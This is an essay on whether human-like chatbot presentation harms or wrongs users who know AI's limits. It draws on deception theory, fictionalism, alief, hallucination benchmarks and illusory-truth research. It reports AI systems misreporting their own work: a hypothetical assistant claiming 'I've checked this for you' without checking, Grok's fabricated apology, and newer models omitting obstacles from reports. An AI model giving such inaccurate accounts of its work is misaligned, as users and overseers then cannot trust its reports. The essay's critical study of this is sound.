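# Human-like and misleading presentation of AI: does it harm users who know its limits?

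## What human-like presentation is and what informed users know

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language, much as a person would. Their replies contain phrases like "I think" and "I'm sorry to hear that", and some of the systems have human names and voices. An *informed user* knows that no person is writing the replies and that they are sometimes false. Many users are informed in this sense. Philosophers, psychologists and lawmakers disagree about whether a human-like manner can still harm these users, or wrong them in some way that falls short of harm. Understanding the dispute requires a few distinctions, because "knowing that it's a machine" involves knowing much less than it seems to.

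### Where the human manner comes from

*Anthropomorphism* means attributing human qualities, such as understanding, intention or feeling, to something that is not human. A *human-like cue* is a product feature that invites users to do this. In *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) list typical cues in conversational agents: first-person pronouns, verbs like "I understand", emotional language like "I feel", emojis, names, voices and avatars. They also note that earlier reviews use the word anthropomorphism loosely, sometimes for the attribution and sometimes for the design features. The distinction matters because a company can remove a cue but not a user's tendency to attribute human qualities, and a user can read a cheerful emoji without attributing any to the product.

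Human-like cues come from both design and training text. *All Too Human* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) lists the name, the human voice and the "typing" icon as designed cues. Designers also wrote the playful personalities of 2010s voice assistants by hand. Language models, however, learn to predict the next word in text that people wrote, which is full of first-hand accounts of human states and experiences, so they produce first-person talk of thoughts and feelings without a designer asking for it. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, says in Ball's *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (2026) that getting a model to write in the third person would require training it entirely on encyclopedias and similar texts.

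Developers can change the manner a chatbot picks up from its training text. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes a study in which researchers adapted psychological tests to 18 models and found that they could both measure a chatbot's apparent personality and shape it precisely. The word "I" may be close to unavoidable, but makers can adjust how warm and confident a commercial assistant sounds. Ball reports that they have a reason to make it sound more so, since many users prefer friendly systems, in practice even over accurate ones.

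### Three false impressions

Suppose an accountant who uses an AI assistant every day, and knows the risks, asks it for a client's filing deadline. The reply opens with a kind word about the busy season, gives a date without hedging, and adds, "I've checked this for you." But the assistant ran no search and opened no document. It produced the sentence about checking the same way it produced the date, by predicting words.

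There are three different things the accountant might now wrongly believe:

- that a person is answering her;
- that the assistant knows the deadline, or has looked it up;
- that it understands her situation, or cares how things turn out for her.

By definition, an informed user won't believe that a person is answering her. She may still believe that the assistant has looked up the date, even though she knows that AI answers can be false, because a source that can make mistakes may still have checked. A colleague, for example, may look up a date and misread the table. "I've checked this for you" is a claim about what happened a few seconds ago. Her general knowledge doesn't contradict it, and it is plausible because many assistants can search the web. The two usual remedies, an *identity disclosure* (a statement that she is dealing with an AI) and an *error warning* (a statement that its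 answers may be wrong), don't contradict it either, since both could be true of an assistant that had checked.

The impression that a model understands or cares is unfounded, but not provably false, because people who study language models disagree about whether the models understand anything. The accountant would still be wrong to treat the wording as evidence, since a model that has learned from human writing will produce "I know how stressful this time of year is" whether or not it understands or cares.

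Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, encountered this problem in the 1960s with ELIZA, a far simpler program. It picked keywords out of what a user typed and turned the sentence back as a question or a prompt. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and surely knew what it was, began typing to it and after a few exchanges asked him to leave the room. The story has become the standard example of a person who responds to a machine as if it understood her while knowing that it is a machine. But it is only an anecdote, and she may just have wanted privacy, as people do when they write in a diary. Experiments that Clifford Nass and colleagues published in 1994 provide better evidence. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the participants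 followed norms of politeness towards computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, although they knew explicitly that they were not dealing with humans. Psychologists have several explanations for why people respond this way despite knowing better.

Professionals, too, can wrongly believe that a system knows or has checked what it asserts, and Ball describes two recent cases. In January 2026, during the scandal over sexualised images that people were making with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, a user asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology". Grok has no means of investigating anything, but it generated a post that expressed regret for "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Reuters included the post in a story as a statement, and several large outlets then reported that the company was taking action, although xAI had issued no such statement.

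In the other case, the publishers Hachette and Cengage are suing Google over its training data, and their lawyers wrote in the complaint that "Gemini confirmed" that a certain novel was in that data. A human author's admission to having read a book is good evidence that they read it, but under the prevailing view of how these models work, Gemini's statement is not evidence of what was in its training data, because a model keeps no accessible record of the texts that went into it.

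Neither case is clear-cut. The reporters seem to have mistaken a chatbot's output for a company's official word, which is partly an error about who was speaking. One of the law firms, Edelson, replied that its complaint rested on long verbatim passages and that it would welcome an argument from Google about what Gemini's remark was worth, so the quotation may have been a tactic. Still, both cases, like the accountant's, depend on a statement in which a system describes its own conduct or past. Such descriptions can mislead even when the system has done real work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays a finding from OpenAI's safety documentation that its two November models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

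### Hallucination and how much it varies

A *hallucination* is a plausible output that is false or unsupported by the source it is supposedly based on. By this definition, "I've checked this for you" is a hallucination if the system didn't check, even if the date is right.

How often models hallucinate depends heavily on the model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by an independent evaluation firm, covers factual recall in business, law, health, the humanities, science and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* puts its size at 3,000 open-answer questions. A model may answer or decline, and the firm computes the hallucination rate as

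incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate measures how often, when a model doesn't give the correct answer, it makes one up instead of responding "I don't know."

Newer models do not reliably guess less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a guessing rate of 50% for both OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Opus 5.5. Three weeks later, on 17 November 2026, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the flagship's newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The earlier report also gave rates of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for the less knowledgeable Gemini 4 Argon. The effort setting also affects the rate. In the firm's latest standings, Carbon at medium effort has the same 4% rate as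 Argon.

A user would want to know what share of the answers a model actually gives are wrong. These percentages don't measure that, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong. For some models, the share can be calculated from other numbers the firm publishes. The test's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the percentage of incorrect answers. The results below are approximate, and the last column excludes partial answers.

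| Model (effort setting) | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Declined or partial | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 4 | 38 | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 13% |

Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the test, but when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time (12 out of 21). About one in eight of its answers is false. Argon gives far fewer correct answers, but also far fewer false ones, because it declines to answer so often. The better model for an accountant depends on how harmful a wrong date would be to her compared with no date.

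These results probably overstate the error rate on everyday questions, since the firm removed questions that had become easy for models. Scores have also risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models gave only slightly more correct answers than incorrect ones, for a net score just above zero. Claude Fable 5.2 now has a net score of 67.

Published "hallucination rates" also don't all measure the same thing. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that the company first gave the model's rate as 4.2%, then as 2% a few hours later. The same model scored 50% on the independent test. A user who correctly remembers one of these numbers may still have a poor idea of how far to trust the system she is using.

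Suppose, however, that the accountant knows that one in eight answers to questions of this difficulty is wrong. She can use that rate to decide how much checking is worthwhile over a year of questions, but she can't use it to tell whether this particular deadline is wrong if the wrong answers read just like the right ones. Since seven in eight answers are right, her most reasonable guess about any single answer is that it is true. Jim Everett, a psychologist who studies trust in AI, told Ball that the systems are good enough at enough tasks that even people who know the risks "can get lulled into a false sense of security". This need not be a lapse in reasoning, because someone can believe that AI makes mistakes in general and still believe every particular thing an AI has ever told them.

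To do better, the accountant needs information about the particular answer. A model provides some if it declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge. People also provide some through a hesitant tone or a remark like "I looked it up this morning". The false statement "I've checked this for you" matters more than the warm words around it because it sounds like the information she needs to decide whether to trust that answer.

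### Harm and wrong

Suppose the date is wrong, she relies on it, and the client pays a penalty for filing late. That is a harm because it leaves somebody worse off, here in money and perhaps in reputation. To *wrong* a person is to treat her in a way she has a claim against, as liars and promise-breakers do. Harms and wrongs often occur together, but either can occur alone. A new bakery that draws customers away from an old one harms the old bakery's owner without wronging anyone. Someone who reads a friend's diary and never mentions it may do no harm, yet most people would say the friend has grounds for complaint.

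Now suppose that the date is right, so the accountant files on time and nobody loses anything. The assistant has still given her a false account of what it did for her, but it is much harder to say whether she has been wronged, partly because it is unclear who could have wronged her. Ordinarily, only an agent answerable for its conduct can wrong someone, and it is doubtful that the assistant is one. The company that trained the assistant, chose its manner and sold it is a likelier candidate, though nobody there wrote the sentence or knew that she would read it.

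In a third version, she distrusts the reply and looks up the deadline herself. The harm is then only a few minutes of her time, and some would say she has nothing to complain about, since the sentence never deceived her.

The distinction also affects what evidence can show. An experiment can test for harm by counting missed errors and bad decisions, and it may find none. It cannot settle whether a company owed the accountant a true account of what its product had done, because that requires an argument about what companies owe their users, including those the presentation does not fool.

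## The view that an informed user is not deceived

One response to the accountant's case is that she knew what she was using. A chatbot that sounds caring may mislead someone who thinks a person is typing, but on this view it does not wrong someone who knows better, just as a magician does not wrong an audience. Several philosophers have developed this response into a detailed position, starting with what it means to deceive.

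### The argument from the definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional philosophical definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The philosopher Thomas Carson also includes causing someone to keep a false belief they already had. Both definitions treat "deceive" as a success verb, meaning that a lie deceives only the people who believe it, though it is still a lie if nobody does.

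The argument then runs as follows:

1. A company deceives a user only if it intentionally causes her to hold, or keep, a false belief.
2. The false beliefs that a human-like manner might cause are that a person is answering, and that the system understands the user or cares about her.
3. An informed user holds neither of these beliefs.
4. So a human-like manner does not deceive an informed user.
5. If a human-like manner wrongs users at all, it does so by deceiving them.
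6. So a human-like manner does not wrong an informed user.

Anyone who thinks a company can wrong people without fooling them will reject step 5, and some accounts of deception and manipulation don't require false belief. The argument also doesn't address harm, since people can lose money or sleep because of things they were never mistaken about.

Step 3 of the argument needs the most support. Knowing that the system is a machine doesn't obviously rule out believing that it understands or cares. Users thank chatbots, confide in them and feel better afterwards, which looks like the behaviour of someone who believes she has a sympathetic listener. Defenders of the argument need to explain how a person could do these things without that belief.

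### Make-believe

Their explanation draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, which Mallory (2023) applies to conversational AI in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. For Walton, something is fictional if the players in a game of make-believe are supposed to imagine it. When children agree that the floor is lava, they are supposed to imagine lava where the carpet is. The carpet is a *prop*, an object whose real features determine what the players should imagine. A prop doesn't have to be made for that purpose. An actor can stab Caesar with a banana, even though it wasn't grown to be a prop. Walton even considers cracks in a rock that happen to spell out the opening of a story, which a reader could enjoy as a story although nobody wrote it.

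On most philosophical accounts of meaning, a chatbot's output is literally meaningless because nothing behind it intends to communicate. Mallory therefore needs a theory that works without an author to explain why users plainly read the output as meaningful. Mallory proposes that they use the text as a prop in a game in which a fictional character is speaking, so they need not be deluded. The character is distinct from the software, as Hamlet is distinct from the actor who plays him.

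Weizenbaum thought his secretary's reaction to ELIZA showed how easily a program could induce delusional thinking. Mallory asks what else she would have believed if she had really taken the program for an intelligent being. Presumably she would have thought she was one of the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about anyone switching the computer off at night. Nothing in the anecdote suggests that she did either. Mallory compares her to a theatregoer who cries when a character dies and feels real grief without believing that anyone has died.

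This reading relies on a general test. A belief connects with a person's other beliefs, plans and worries, while something imagined mostly stays within the pretence. For example, a widower who exchanges messages with a program that imitates his late wife does not tell the bank that she is alive. The philosopher Tom Roberts applies similar reasoning to today's users in a 2026 paper, summarised in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*. He observes that people grow fond of chatbots, yet have few qualms about wiping their memory or switching them off, and don't worry that the chatbots are lonely between conversations.

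That observation supports the make-believe account less than it seems to. A person might sincerely believe that a chatbot understands her questions but can't suffer, and so have no qualms about switching it off. Users' lack of qualms is therefore evidence that they don't believe the chatbot has feelings, but it is little evidence of whether they believe it understands. Mallory also grants that some users are deluded, and argues only that delusion is neither necessary nor normal.

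Another weakness of the account is that it treats the character as imaginary. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, describe a dispute over whether the characters that language models simulate have beliefs, desires and intentions. They use the term "illusionists" for those, including the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who hold that the characters are only projections in the user's mind. If the illusionists are wrong, some of what fictionalists call make-believe is accurate.

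The argument that an informed user is not deceived would hold even if an AI system could understand its user. Her belief that it understands her would then be true, and causing a true belief is not deception. A user who can't decide whether the system understands her has no false belief either. The argument is harder to apply to a user who is sure that the system understands her when it doesn't, because knowing that it is a machine won't prevent this mistake.

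Friend and Goffin (2025) argue in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* that the theory helps explain how people interact with chatbots but doesn't resolve the ethical concerns, which include emotional dependency, exploitation and loss of autonomy. These harms could arise without false beliefs, just as a man can neglect his friends for a video game without thinking that its characters exist.

### Illusion as a joint performance

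In 1993, Bruce Tognazzini, a former Apple software designer, compared interface design to stage magic. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, reconstructs the ethics of honesty in that comparison. In this account, a magician may play a character with supernatural powers but must not claim to have them outside the theatre. Likewise, a designer may create a warm and intelligent character as long as users know that the warmth and intelligence belong to the character and not to the computer.

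Coeckelbergh finds this attractive but thinks it treats the audience as too passive. Users of a companion robot talk to it, respond to it and carry the story of the companionship forward, so designer, user and machine perform together, and the user is not just watching an illusion someone else has made. This makes the user partly responsible for the result. It also strengthens the case that nobody has wronged her, because she is helping to create the sense of company and could stop.

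Coeckelbergh gives only qualified support to the view that an informed user is not deceived. Ferrario and colleagues note that some writers on companion apps cite Coeckelbergh for the claim that an illusion need not be a problem if users know about it. Coeckelbergh's own paper accepts that a performance may be unobjectionable when everyone knows it is a show, but calls it a problem if someone claims that the machine really has emotions. An advertisement for a chatbot that "truly cares" would make that claim. Coeckelbergh also asks whether a given performance is good for the people in it, and points out that some participants have more power than others to shape it; a company, for example, can change its chatbot's replies overnight.

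### Consent and benefit

Someone who knows that her *companion chatbot* (a conversational AI built for a continuing personal relationship) is software may still lose sight of this for an hour, as people can get carried away by a novel. Defenders of the view can answer that she agreed to this. Audiences pay magicians to fool them, so it would be strange for them to complain about being fooled. Ferrario and colleagues report that Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay, who have written on the ethics of companion apps, think deception may be acceptable when it is consensual and the deceiver has no malign intent. Consent also counts for more when people understand what they are agreeing to, so informed users are best placed to give it.

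Users' consent would count for more still if they chose how human the system sounds. In *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) propose that designers put human-like cues on a sliding scale. The system would estimate how human the user wants it to sound, and the user could override that estimate. A user who has turned up the warmth has little ground to complain about it, while one who never changed the default has consented in a much weaker sense.

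In the same paper, Xiao and colleagues think that researchers have focused on the risks of human-like systems and should instead treat human-likeness as something designers can adjust to a user's goals. Talking to a system in familiar terms takes less effort than learning how to operate it. They cite work in which human-like agents provided realistic training for students, helped patients follow advice from virtual consultations, strengthened the working relationship between patients and therapists, and made legal tools accessible to people without legal training.

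Other defenders emphasise comfort. Ferrario and colleagues reviewed 22 ethical studies and found claims that human-like chatbots bring relief, make people more open to care and widen access to it. Nautilus' *What’s Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025) quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom's view that AI companions can "make for better company than many real people do" and could offer something to lonely people.

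If these benefits are real, making every assistant sound impersonal would deprive users of them, including users who were never fooled. The make-believe account also suggests that an assistant could comfort users who fully understand its limits, just as a film can console someone who knows that the people in it are actors.

However, the evidence for the benefits is thin. Xiao and colleagues ran no user studies. Only six of the 22 studies in the review were empirical, and Ferrario and colleagues think the lack of mature empirical work may be one reason researchers have written so much less about benefits than about risks. They also cite Stefanie Klein's 2025 meta-analysis of experiments on text-based chatbots, which found that human-like cues slightly increased social responses such as rapport and trust. But extra trust benefits a user only if the system is trustworthy.

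### Dosages and deadlines

A nurse who asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of a drug wants an answer to believe and act on, and is not playing along with a fiction. The same is true of the accountant who asks for a deadline. The argument at the start of this section covers only the beliefs that a person is answering and that the system understands or cares, not the belief that the assistant has looked something up. If the accountant gets that belief from "I've checked this for you", it is false whether or not she regards the assistant as a fictional character.

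Mallory holds that people sometimes use make-believe to learn about the real world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and so learns roughly where Crotone is. Mallory thinks pocket calculators work in a similar way. A calculator knows no arithmetic, but people treat the marks on its display as answers to their questions, and they learn from it because the marks reliably match the correct results.

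This explains how an informed user can learn from a chatbot or pick up an error from one, since she comes to believe its answer outside the game as well. People are right to trust calculators because calculators are reliable, but Mallory leaves open how much trust any particular chatbot deserves. The sentence about checking is worse than an ordinary mistake because the accountant uses it to judge whether the date is right, when the checking happened only in the game and no real search took place.

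A fictional setting does not excuse every sentence spoken in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an actor who tries to make the audience believe that he himself is dying by delivering a line about his life being too short. On the traditional definition of lying, this is a lie, even though the words belong to the play. The same entry discusses polite untruths, such as a servant telling an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home." The servant doesn't lie if both of them understand this to mean that Madam would rather not see the visitor. A chatbot's "I'm sorry to hear that" may be a similar formula, but "I've checked this for you" is not, because it has no other meaning that everyone understands.

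Consent has a similar limit. A patient who agrees to an operation accepts the risk that it will fail, but she doesn't agree to a false report that the surgeon counted the instruments. The accountant who chose a friendly assistant with an error warning accepted its tone and some risk of wrong dates, but not made-up accounts of where the dates came from.

Even the argument that human-like design benefits users gives little support here. Xiao and colleagues want human-like cues to match what a system can do. They advise designers to limit conversational language in finance, signs of reasoning in search engines, and human-like behaviour in legal bots, where it can suggest false authority. An assistant that looks up filing deadlines partly fits all three categories.

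### How defenders can reply

Carson's work on lying suggests one reply. Carson holds that a liar guarantees the truth of what he says, and that the setting can cancel the guarantee. When two hardened negotiators both know that "that is the highest I can go" is routinely untrue, neither is lying to the other. Perhaps an informed user is in the same position, since she knows that AI makes things up and the company has told her so. (A similar thought about what readers know helped OpenAI in the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*.)

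But companies sell assistants for people to rely on, whereas negotiators don't ask each other to rely on their figures. The reply would also have the awkward consequence that the worse a product's reputation for accuracy, the less reason its users would have to complain. Carson criticised a rival theory for a similar implication, that a notoriously dishonest person cannot lie to people who he knows distrust him, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Carson's own theory implies the same.

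Defenders might say instead that nobody at the company meant the accountant to believe anything false. Ferrario and colleagues report a related point from the philosopher Marchegiani, that if deception requires an intention to mislead, human-like AI may cause false beliefs without deceiving anyone. How far this excuses the company depends on how deception is defined. In one of Carson's versions, a deceiver need not think the claim is false, so long as he doesn't think it true. A man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe, and persuades a woman that it is, deceives her if it is dangerous. A company whose product reports checks that may never have happened is in a somewhat similar position, though it is harder to show that the company intends anyone to believe a particular report. A lack of intent would excuse the company just as much if the user believed every word the product generated,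 so it can't show that a user's knowledge removes the wrong.

A better reply is that the fault lay in the hallucinated date rather than the friendly tone. If the assistant had given only the wrong date, the accountant would probably still have filed late. This seems right about the kind word on the busy season, but it is less convincing about the sentence on checking, which imitates a colleague describing her own work. Defenders could concede that point and keep most of their view. They would still hold that warmth doesn't deceive an informed user, but would agree that companies should stop their products from reporting work that never took place.

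Fisher argues in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI* that developers should make it clear to users that an AI agent is a fictional individual. That would help with apparent feelings, but a general label doesn't show which sentences to take literally. A theatre audience can easily distinguish the actors from the usher who points out the fire exit, but a chatbot delivers both fiction and fact in one voice, often in one paragraph. Roberts, who defends the fictionalist view, considers this mixture distinctive of chatbots and warns in Neuroscience News that friendly, convincing characters may persuade users of things that are false. To protect the accountant, a label would have to indicate, within a single reply, that the sympathy is part of the act and whether the search really happened.

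## The view that the impression outlasts the knowledge

Labelling a chatbot's sympathy as part of an act would protect users only if they responded according to what they know. Many psychologists and some philosophers doubt that they do. On their view, a human-like manner can leave a *persistent impression*, a sense that the system knows, understands or cares, which continues to affect how a person behaves after someone has told her otherwise. A user who thanks a chatbot may be responding out of habit, without applying what she knows, rather than playing a game of make-believe. She may even deny having responded.

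### Politeness to a computer

The best-known evidence is Nass and colleagues' work on politeness towards computers. In one experiment at Stanford, a computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test and scored it, displaying praise for its own teaching along the way. The students then rated the computer's performance, some on the same computer and others on an identical one in another room.

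People usually give a kinder answer to a teacher who asks "How was my teaching?" than to a third party who asks about that teacher. The students treated the computer the same way. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, reports that their ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. The program had hardly any human-like features. It had no face or voice, and it referred to itself as "this computer" rather than "I".

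The participants used computers regularly and firmly denied having been polite to one. In later experiments, people did more favours for a computer that had helped them than for a different computer, and responded to a computer's flattery as warmly as to praise they knew to be sincere. They still insisted they weren't applying the rules of etiquette.

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed this research and concluded that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly". The term comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) used it for complex social behaviour that people carry out without attending to the details that matter. In their study, someone asked to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the favour was small, adding "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, worked about as well as giving a real reason. Nass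 and Moon explain the politeness similarly. The session has the form of a conversation, so people follow the rules of conversation without attending to the fact that they are dealing with a computer, even though they know it perfectly well.

The photocopier study also points to a limit, since the empty reason worked no better than no reason when the favour was large. People presumably paid more attention to the reason then. Participants in Nass's politeness experiment lost nothing by flattering a computer, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would persist if accuracy mattered.

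*Source orientation in human-computer interaction* (Sundar and Nass, 2000) gives reason to doubt that the students had the programmer's feelings in mind. Sundar and Nass told some participants that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers, but the interaction was identical. The two groups responded differently, which is hard to explain if people at a computer are imagining a programmer anyway.

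In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) drew the boldest conclusion from this research programme, writing that everyone treats media like real life and that "thinking will not make it go away". Their explanation was evolutionary. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was alive, so people never needed an automatic way to tell real social behaviour from an imitation.

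### Who sees a mind, and when

Other psychologists expect more variation. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed that three factors determine how much a person anthropomorphises something:

- how readily knowledge about people comes to mind and seems to apply to it;
- how much the person wants to understand and predict its behaviour;
- how much the person wants social contact.

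A chatbot that writes fluent English immediately brings to mind what users know about people. It is also hard to predict, which matters for the second factor. Across five studies in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues found that people anthropomorphised a nonhuman agent more when the researchers made it seem unpredictable. Informed users know that AI makes errors nobody can foresee, and that knowledge might make them more inclined to think of the system as a person, though these studies didn't test it.

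The theory also leaves room for knowledge to help, because someone who knows how language models work can draw on more than her knowledge of people. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites research suggesting that users who understand chatbots as statistical models respond differently from those who treat them as conscious. It also cites research in which lonelier users anthropomorphised chatbots more and trusted them more. If so, the impression affects some people more than others, and thinking may reduce it.

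### Belief and alief

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing in different directions, and one line looks longer. A person who measures the lines learns that they are equal, but one still looks longer. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) describes a similar gap between what people believe and how they feel and act.

One of Gendler's examples is the Skywalk, a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. Visitors who step onto it believe that it will hold, yet many feel dizzy, and a reporter saw one woman clutching a guard's arm. In another example, Gendler was traveling, had left her wallet at home, and borrowed cash from a friend. While explaining that she had no wallet, she rummaged in her bag for the wallet to put the money in.

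Gendler calls the state behind such behaviour an *alief*. It combines a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act, and a person's surroundings can trigger it regardless of what she believes. On the Skywalk, part of the alief is "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!" Gendler argues that more familiar explanations fail. The visitors don't doubt that the glass will hold them, or they would never step onto it. Gendler hadn't forgotten that her wallet was missing, since she was talking about its absence as she searched. And people aren't deceiving themselves, because they readily say what they believe.

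A chatbot user's alief might be something like "Someone is listening. Be nice. Tell them more." She could have this alief even if she firmly believes she is typing to a program that predicts words.

Alief is a rival explanation to make-believe. One of Gendler's cases is Walton's example of Charles, who shrieks in a cinema when a green slime on the screen seems to approach him. Walton treats this as part of a game of make-believe, and Mallory's comparison of Weizenbaum's secretary to a weeping theatregoer relies on the same idea. Gendler considers alief more primitive than imagination because it triggers behaviour directly. If Gendler is right, a user can feel understood without agreeing to play, and may not be able to end the feeling by deciding to stop. Coeckelbergh's point that the user helps to create the illusion would then be weaker grounds for holding her responsible for it.

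Philosophers disagree about whether alief exists. Some critics think perception, imagination, desire and belief can together explain all of Gendler's cases. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, instead proposes that people who sincerely say one thing but regularly act as if another were true are in an "in-between" state, where it isn't quite right to say either that they believe what they say or that they don't.

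The choice between these accounts affects the argument that an informed user is not deceived. If she has only an alief that the chatbot cares, she holds no false belief, and the company has not deceived her in the traditional sense, although it may still have influenced her. If she is in between believing and not believing this, it is only partly true that she has no false belief.

### Taking statements as true

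Alief better fits the impression that a chatbot cares than the claim "I've checked this for you". The accountant has no settled belief that the assistant didn't check, so she can accept the claim without overriding anything she knows. She only has to believe what she is told, as people usually do.

The communication researcher Timothy Levine uses the term "truth-default" for people's habit, in ordinary conversation, of taking what others tell them as true without considering whether it might be false, until something makes them suspicious. The habit is reasonable because most people are honest most of the time and conversation would be exhausting without it. Reeves and Nass made a similar claim about media, that "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic". A permanent warning about errors might arouse suspicion the first time someone reads it, but the warning is the same whether the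 answer is true or false.

Research on repetition goes further, because it tests people who do have the relevant knowledge. In a typical experiment, participants read some statements and later judge whether each statement in a mix of old and new ones is true. They tend to rate the old ones as truer, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. The usual explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

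Fazio and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that repetition made falsehoods seem truer even when participants had the knowledge to judge them. Psychologists had previously assumed that repetition had this effect only when people didn't know the answer. On that assumption, repeating that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth shouldn't sway someone who knows that it's the Pacific.

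They also compared two models of what happens in a participant's head. Let *K* be the probability that she retrieves the relevant knowledge, *F* the probability that ease of processing leads her to answer "true", and *G* the probability that she guesses "true" when she has nothing else to go on. The probability that she calls a false statement true is then:

- if ease comes first: *F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *K*)*G*
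- if knowledge comes first: (1 − *K*)[*F* + (1 − *F*)*G*]

Repetition increases *F*. If a reader is certain to retrieve the right answer, *K* is 1. The knowledge-first formula then gives zero however often she has read the falsehood, while the ease-first formula gives *F*, so repetition still misleads her. Fazio and colleagues found that the ease-first model fitted their data better.

That conclusion is now in dispute. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) identified a technical flaw in the original knowledge-first model, and a corrected version fitted the results of two new experiments better than the ease-first model did. In the first experiment, which had 198 participants, repetition had an effect of 0.17 standard deviations for wildly implausible falsehoods, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for true statements. So knowledge seems to offer considerable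 but incomplete protection.

The illusory truth effect is well established. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with more than 31,000 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for signs of publication bias. They also describe earlier work in which labelling a claim "disputed" made little difference, while labelling it "false" removed the effect. This supports the idea that people need information about the specific claim.

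An assistant that opens every other reply with "I understand" repeats a claim about itself hundreds of times a year. This repetition might make the claim seem truer even to a user who rejects it, but that is speculation. The experiments mostly used trivia, headlines and marketing claims, and nothing in them depended on a human-like manner. They show only that a statement can seem true to people who know better.

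### Ordinary deception

These mechanisms fit what the media scholar Simone Natale calls "banal deception", meaning everyday illusions that are built into useful products and work on people who know they are dealing with a machine. In *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, Bhat and Long (2025) draw on Natale's book *Deceitful Media* to argue that chatbots spread "affective misinformation" by seeming to understand when they do not. They cite a study in which middle-school students called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial.

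The students may have meant less than Bhat and Long suggest. A person can call a sympathy card thoughtful without believing that it can think. Natale's term also stretches the traditional definition of deception.

In *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, a post on an Oxford practical-ethics blog, Reinecke worries mainly about hallucination. Reinecke argues that people are prone to see agents where there are none. When Heider and Simmel showed people a short film of moving shapes, all but one described the shapes as characters who fought, chased or tried to escape. Language is an even stronger sign of an agent, since babies already treat communication as a sign of one. People also trust human-like AI more, which makes it harder for them to tell its true statements from its false ones. Reinecke therefore doubts that the disclaimer "ChatGPT can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen is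 enough.

These examples don't quite establish that knowledge has no effect. The easiest way to describe the film is to say that the triangles chase each other, and presumably nobody who said so was concerned for the triangles afterwards. Reinecke also discusses Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. His case shows that technical expertise doesn't prevent anthropomorphism, but because he changed his mind about what the system was, it doesn't show that the impression persists in people who haven't. The post doesn't report a trial of the disclaimer, so its doubt about the disclaimer is a prediction. Researchers have since tested that prediction in trials of warnings.

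### Whether the impression changes what people do

Those who think that knowing AI's limits protects users can accept that automatic responses exist but deny that they matter much. Charles shrieks but stays in his seat. Gendler herself says that people in her cases would bet on what they believe if asked to bet. A carpenter who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines will cut a board to the measured length, even if the lines still look unequal. A user might feel that a chatbot cares and still check its answer before filing a tax return.

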